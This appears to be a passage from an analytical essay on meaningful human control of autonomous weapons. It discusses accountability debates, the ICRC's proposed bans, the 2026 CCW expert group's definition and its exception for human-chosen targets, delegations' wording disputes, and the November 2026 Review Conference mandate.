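One of the failures they studied was the shooting down of an Iran Air airliner in 1988, which killed 290 people. The captain of an American warship made the decision to fire, but he mistakenly believed that a fighter was attacking. In 2003, American Patriot air defence systems shot down two allied aircraft and killed their pilots. Horowitz and Scharre cite this case as a real example of the worry about accountability.

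Defenders of these systems can reply that a crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, and that requiring human approval for each shot could get everyone on the ship killed. They can add that people misidentified aircraft long before computers helped them. Accidents show that control failed in those cases, but showing that it has declined over the decades would require a comparison with how crews made similar decisions with less automation. Even so, Bode and Watts argue well against using familiarity as the test. Horowitz and Scharre note that automatic defences have existed for decades without raising significant legal questions, but this may only mean that few people asked.

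### Control through the targeting process

Ekelhof argues that the debate focuses too much on the relationship between one operator and one weapon, when control in a military operation is spread across the whole targeting process. If staff officers have already chosen and checked a fixed target, asking how much control the pilot had over the bomb would miss most of the human decisions.

Mark Roorda, whom Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss, goes further and argues that following NATO's targeting procedures can keep an autonomous weapon under sufficient control even if no operator takes part in the final stage. In his view, commanders either use the weapon where it will behave as they intend, or knowingly use it elsewhere and are to blame.

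Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control does not require someone to steer the weapon or decide at the last moment. They object that Roorda overlooks the possibility that a commander follows the procedure without understanding the weapon. People who rely on computers may also come to feel less responsible for the results. A procedure provides control only if someone involved in it meets the tracing condition.

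Amoroso and Tamburrini criticise a similar Dutch approach because it may leave the weapon unrestrained after deployment, which they consider especially troubling when civilians are present. This objection is more serious for a searching munition than for the pilot's bomb. The targeting staff examined the building the bomb will hit, but they could not examine a truck that drives into the search area four hours later. Careful work at headquarters can make up for an operator's lack of choice only if it covers what the weapon strikes.

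### The campaigners and the Red Cross in 2026

In an advocacy paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) recommends banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and restricting the development and use of the rest. In a working paper that August, the ICRC endorsed the draft elements before the GGE as a strong enough basis for treaty negotiations, but proposed adding the ban on targeting people and a rule limiting autonomous weapons to striking objects that are military by nature.

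The proposed ban covers any weapon that is "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" or whose target profile represents people. The quoted wording closely resembles the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty banning those mines. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks on civilians or on soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police would use them and that armed groups and criminals would obtain them.

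A munition that searched for human shapes would be illegal under this ban, however well it told soldiers from civilians. The ban would not cover a munition that searched for tanks, even though it would kill their crews, because its target profile describes a vehicle. So the ban would not by itself protect crews who surrender while standing beside their tanks. It probably would not cover a drone locked on to a soldier whom its pilot had marked either, since the ICRC does not consider a weapon autonomous just because it locks on to a pre-defined target.

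Opponents could argue that a munition able to recognise soldiers might kill fewer civilians than a barrage of shells, and in some places, such as an open front line that civilians have left, they may be right. The ICRC's case depends partly on the fact that nobody can ensure a weapon built for that front line stays there. The experience with mines also suggests that a simple ban is easier to apply than a rule about how well a weapon must distinguish between people.

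The ban on unpredictable weapons is harder to apply, because predictability depends on the surroundings as well as the weapon. Banning a weapon outright makes most sense when its users could not foresee its effects in any surroundings, perhaps because it keeps changing its own target profile. For other weapons, regulation would have to rely on the limits on area, time and targets.

Campaigners still want the treaty to include control itself. Early in 2025, Article 36 complained in *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the 'rolling text'* that the draft did not clearly require users to understand a system and its likely effects. In its *Statement on Box V* (March 2026), Stop Killer Robots welcomed measures to improve that understanding and argued that meaningful accountability is impossible without meaningful human control.

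Human Rights Watch asked states for an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack "meaningful human control, or context-appropriate human judgment and control", and said that the substance mattered more than the term. On that view, supporters of the original phrase could accept a text that did not contain it, as long as the text set out what people have to know and do.

By August 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. Of these, 66 were members of the CCW, slightly more than half of its 128 members. Because the CCW decides by consensus, a single member could still prevent negotiations by objecting.

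## The 2026 Geneva text and its exception for chosen targets

On 4 September 2026 the GGE agreed on a working definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems and a set of possible rules for a future agreement on them. The definition excludes a weapon when people have chosen the specific target, or specific group of targets, it will attack. It therefore covers a munition sent to attack any truck, but not a missile sent to attack one chosen truck. During the final week, states were still arguing about what counts as choosing a target and how long that choice remains valid.

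The agreed text is part of the GGE's final report, which the UN's disarmament office lists as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3 (UNODA, 2026). It is not a treaty. The GGE was asked to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the instrument would be binding. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the GGE, told a preparatory meeting a week later that the work had taken 30 days of formal sessions over three years, according to a United Nations transcript. Software produces these transcripts and the UN does not treat them as official records, so words quoted from them may be wrong.

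### How the wording changed

The December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. Acheson (2026) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* that this version restored the word "identify", added a subparagraph and dropped a definition of "lethal".

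In den Bosch circulated a revised draft on 5 June 2026 and put it into the draft final report in July. In August he circulated further suggestions, which he described as a way to explore compromises, not a new draft, according to the United Nations (2026) transcript of the session's opening. One suggestion added a second "specific" to the exception, so that it would cover a specific target or a *specific* group of targets. Delegations disliked the term "functionally integrated". Israel found it ambiguous and possibly too broad, and several delegations preferred to say that the components "operate together".

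The 2025 drafts called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The agreed text refers to "control and human judgment" and deals with context in a separate paragraph. The change in word order mattered a good deal to some governments.

In den Bosch removed the old paragraph 34 from the new draft he presented on 3 September. According to the United Nations (2026) transcript, he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" in the paragraph because it sounded like treaty language, while "should" might weaken duties that states already have. He said the paragraph could return in future negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal, and Austria said the paragraph dealt with manufacturing, among other things.

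### What a system can do

A few hours before the GGE adopted the report, In den Bosch read out the GGE's understanding of the definition in paragraph 25. In the United Nations transcript, he says that the words "is capable of" govern everything that follows them. Neither the purpose a system was designed for nor its main function matters. The GGE had considered proposals for tests based on these criteria but had not adopted them.

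A test based on capability is harder to evade. A manufacturer could say that it designed a munition for operators who approve every strike, even though its software also lets it strike without approval. Bode and Watts suspected that many loitering munitions have this latent ability, and under the chair's reading it counts.

It may be difficult to establish what a weapon can do, however, because much of it depends on software. A drone that follows a marked truck may already have a camera and processor good enough to search for trucks, and need only a software update to do so. It is unclear from the chair's statement whether a capability counts if an army could add it in an afternoon. It probably should not, since a great many drones would then qualify, but this means an update could change a drone's status without visibly changing the drone.

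States also disagreed over whether the definition should mention lethal force. Greece and Israel wanted it to, while Belgium feared that this would leave out weapons that do not kill. Under paragraph 25(b), a weapon can meet the definition even if a particular use of it causes no death, so a munition that destroys an unattended radar can still be covered.

### Choosing a group

The chair reads "specific group of targets" as a group that the people planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. If they give the system only a category, and the system determines which objects in that category to attack, the definition applies. United States policy similarly distinguishes a discrete group from a type of target.

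Bangladesh wanted the text to say "group of specific targets" instead of "specific group of targets". According to the United Nations (2026) transcript of 31 August, it argued that the existing wording could let a system pick out individuals within a broader category, and that human control should extend to determining the specific targets. The Red Cross had suggested the same change, and Panama, Colombia and New Zealand supported it.

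The two phrases give different results for a convoy. Suppose a scout reports about ten army trucks on a road, and an officer orders an attack on the convoy without knowing anything about the individual trucks. The officer has determined a specific group, but it is doubtful that he has determined a group of specific targets, since he could not say whether the seventh vehicle is a truck or an ambulance. Under Bangladesh's wording, the definition would have covered this attack unless someone had looked at each vehicle.

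Spain thought the extra "specific" added nothing, because the word already applied to the group. South Korea suggested that the GGE could keep the chair's wording if everyone agreed on what it meant. The GGE did roughly that, keeping the phrase unchanged while the chair's statement ruled out the broadest interpretation, under which "all enemy trucks" would be a specific group. The statement did not require anyone to examine each member of a group.

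### A choice that goes stale

Brazil raised a different objection, which Ireland, Pakistan and others shared. They argued that even if a person has chosen a specific target, that person's assessment becomes less reliable the longer and farther the weapon travels. Ireland therefore called the exception a loophole. Germany, which wanted a broad definition, thought Brazil's proposal might address the concern that exempting systems like fire-and-forget munitions would make the definition too narrow.

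Suppose an officer picks out a convoy on a road, and that in each hour there is a one in ten chance that it turns off and other traffic takes its place. If a missile arrives within a minute, the officer's information is almost certainly still good. If a munition arrives after six hours, the chance that the convoy is still on the road is

0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53.

The officer chose the same convoy in both cases, but in the second he is little better informed than someone tossing a coin.

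Brazil proposed that the exception apply only if people had also determined the circumstances of the engagement. The chair tried a shorter version. By the next morning, according to the United Nations (2026) transcript of 1 September, delegations had several versions to choose from.

| Who proposed it | What people would have to do, besides choosing the target | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The chair | Determine the moment of engagement | Some weapons wait for a target, so nobody can know the moment beforehand |
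| United Kingdom | Determine the circumstances of engagement | Nobody controls the weather or what the enemy does |
| United States | Determine the timing of the attack | It does not mention distance or surroundings |
| Singapore | Take into account the anticipated circumstances | A crew could do this and still launch on old information |
| China | Possibly consider the moment, depending on the situation | It would not be a condition at all |

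China objected to the chair's version because it feared that the condition would classify many non-autonomous weapons as autonomous. It said that since the First World War, armies have used weapons that are set off by something other than the operator, who cannot know exactly when this will happen. Singapore's objection to the British version was also reasonable, because an operator can set limits on a mission but cannot "determine" a storm.

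Israel opposed any condition about the moment of engagement. In its view, the essential question is who determines the target, and the critical judgement is complete once a person has done so. This is a coherent account of who made the choice, but it does not answer Ireland's objection. Ireland had not denied that a person chose the target, but was concerned that the facts behind the choice could change while the weapon was on its way. A definition meant to identify weapons that need extra safeguards has good reason to account for such changes.

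When the chair recorded the GGE's understanding on 4 September, he explained who must determine the group but not how old their information might be. His statement therefore doesn't support the argument that a choice expires. The attackers would still have to verify the target under Article 57 or customary law, which apply whether or not a weapon meets the definition.

### One missile, one munition and one drone

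A missile locked on one truck falls outside the definition because its crew has chosen the specific target. This seems to be true even if the missile could have searched for a target itself. On this reading, a Brimstone missile is outside the definition when it follows a laser, but inside it when it searches a set area for armoured vehicles.

This makes the rules on testing and legal review hard to apply, since officials must do both long before anyone knows how a crew will use a particular missile. The best solution would be to treat a missile that can search as an autonomous weapon in testing and review, and to apply the exception only to attacks in which people have chosen the target. The chair's emphasis on capability supports this, although he did not state it explicitly.

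A munition that circles over a valley looking for any army truck meets the definition, even if the valley is small, soldiers have closed it to civilians, or the search lasts only ten minutes. But as with the American directive, a munition sent after a battalion of tanks last seen yesterday could fall outside the definition, because the chair's example of a specific group is a particular formation. This second attack is more likely to go wrong than the first.

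Norway's interpretation would prevent this. Norway understood the exception to cover only one highly individualised target, such as a vehicle with a known licence plate, or one group whose members are in the same place at the same time, such as "that convoy of enemy tanks moving down that road". A battalion scattered over a district would not qualify. This reading is stricter than the chair's statement, which does not require the members of a formation to be close together.

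Norway said that if an operator selects enemy combatants A, B and C in different parts of the battlefield, the exception does not apply, however precisely the operator has identified each of them. Oddly, an army could respond by launching a separate weapon at each man and calling this three attacks, each with one specific target. The restriction makes more sense for a single weapon sent after all three, because that weapon would determine which man to attack first and need longer to find them all.

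A drone that follows a truck its pilot has marked falls outside the definition. It seems to stay outside even if it loses the truck behind a barn and hits a farmer's truck instead, because the pilot had determined the specific target. But if developers set the drone to attack any army truck once it has lost the first, its orders include a category of targets. The drone would then fall within the definition from the moment it began to look for another truck, and arguably from the start.

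### Control before launch and control afterwards

The phrase "human judgement and control" had left room for disagreement since 2025. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the chair asked delegations that year whether "context-appropriate" meant that people could sometimes exercise judgement and control indirectly, for instance before the system selects and engages a target. If so, a crew could satisfy the phrase by setting a good search area and then leaving the system unsupervised.

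By September 2026 nearly everyone who spoke on the matter accepted that some control could be indirect. According to the United Nations (2026) transcript of 1 September, Israel supported the change to "control and human judgment" because it thought the old phrase, treated as one concept, was easy to read as requiring continuous control over a system in operation. Britain also supported the change, arguing that control includes mechanisms other than a person's direct control of the weapon, but that a human must make the judgements the law requires. Greece preferred the earlier wording but accepted the new one because the paragraph made clear that humans exercise the control.

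The Red Cross agreed that the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon. It requires people to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a particular attack. A crew firing a missile already locked on a target can do this before launch, but a weapon that searches for six hours needs tight limits or a way for people to intervene after launch.

Another proposal would have required people to remain able to put their judgement into effect throughout the system's operation. Singapore objected that this seemed to demand constant human control, which would contradict the idea of autonomy and be impossible for an air defence system with seconds to act. Singapore was right about air defence, but the objection has less force for a munition that loiters for hours, because people have plenty of time to act if it has a working data link.

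The text lists measures that let users exercise judgement and control, including limits on targets, time and area. The Red Cross pointed out that the draft set no maximum area or search time. It also noted that some of the measures required only that users *can* impose a limit, not that they do. A munition with an adjustable timer could meet the requirement even if its crew left the timer at six hours. The Red Cross called the measures a minimum and wanted them all to apply to every autonomous weapon. Canada did not think the measures were cumulative obligations, and Bangladesh worried that the wording had made the safeguards optional.

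The text treats understanding similarly. In den Bosch said it is difficult to ensure that someone understands a system, so the revised draft required that the system "can be understood". That wording will help a commander who asks how a munition recognises trucks, but it won't protect anybody if the commander never asks. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition is no stricter on this point.

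### Changing the mission, and answering for it

Paragraph 36(d) limits how far a system may change its own mission parameters, the instructions people have set for its mission. The limit appears to apply to material changes. In den Bosch said on 3 September that the draft now used "material" throughout because words such as "substantially" were ambiguous, though "material" may not be much clearer.

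Suppose a crew sends a munition to look for tanks in one valley until noon. If it flies around a thunderstorm and continues its search, it has changed its route but not its mission. If it finds no tanks and moves on to the next valley, it has changed the area. If it starts to attack lorries, it has changed the kind of target. The changes of area and target are clearly material, since either could endanger people the crew never considered.

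Under the rule, people must decide the assigned objective. This would forbid much of what Sparrow's aircraft does, but it places few limits on the searching munitions that armies have now. The rule may matter more for systems that learn or replan during a mission.

But a crew can set the parameters so broadly, such as "any military vehicle in this province this week", that the munition has hardly anything to change. The rule preserves the limits the crew sets but does not restrict how broad they may be. For that, the text relies on the measures limiting targets, time and area.

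The draft continued to recognise that responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines, which Stop Killer Robots welcomed in *Box V* (2026). In September, Armenia was glad that the text had kept a responsible human chain of command and control. This principle rules out the excuse that a drone went "rogue", but it leaves open who in the chain should answer for a strike. The official who approved the munition and the officer who chose the area may each accept the principle and still hold the other responsible.

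### Türkiye, Russia and Austria on the same report

Before joining the consensus, Türkiye, whose company STM makes the Kargu, said that the report creates no new obligations and that "must" refers only to duties a state already has. This matters because Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I. Türkiye also said that "control and human judgment" sets no standard beyond existing law and does not require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use.

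Türkiye also said that paragraph 36(d) does not rule out autonomous functions within parameters that a human has already authorised, including navigation and self-protection. Navigation is uncontroversial, as with the thunderstorm. Self-protection could mean dodging a missile or firing at whoever launched it. If an officer authorised return fire in advance, the weapon would be attacking people whom nobody had picked out, and the definition's first sentence would apply even if the officer called it self-protection.

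Russia welcomed the report at the preparatory meeting and agreed that human control helps ensure compliance with the law. It also said that states should decide the specific forms and methods of that control for themselves. It saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted the GGE to remain a forum for discussion. But if each state decides what control requires, it's hard to see how one state could show that another had too little.

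The result fell well below Austria's expectations. It complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, after three years of work. But it called the agreed elements a solid basis for a protocol, and argued that another mandate only for discussion would not resolve the outstanding issues. Austria and Russia therefore disagreed mainly about whether states should turn the report's words into binding rules, and less about the words themselves.

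### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's members had to decide the next step at their Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 November to the early hours of 21 November. They gave the GGE two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

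Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots had asked for more, jointly calling for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol (*Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations on binding rules. According to Khaama Press, citing Reuters, about 100 countries supported such rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach (*UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*).

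Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which cites the Swiss broadcaster RTS. The difference may not affect the daily work much, since in September delegations had spent days bargaining over "specific" and "circumstances" even though, as France reminded them, they had no mandate to negotiate a treaty. The word matters more at the end of the process, because a government that has agreed only to develop an instrument can accept every paragraph and still refuse to be bound by it.

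Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument remained open. The UN Secretary-General had wanted one by the end of 2026. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and pointed to a resolution calling for negotiations, which 163 states had supported in a UN General Assembly committee in October. Advocates blamed major military powers, including Russia and the United States, for resisting stronger language, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026), which relays the Associated Press.

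The new mandate goes further than the old one, which let the GGE formulate only elements and required it to leave their nature open. The GGE must now develop the instrument itself and say what kind it should be. But a single objection in the CCW could still block a binding protocol in 2028, whereas the General Assembly can adopt a resolution over objections.
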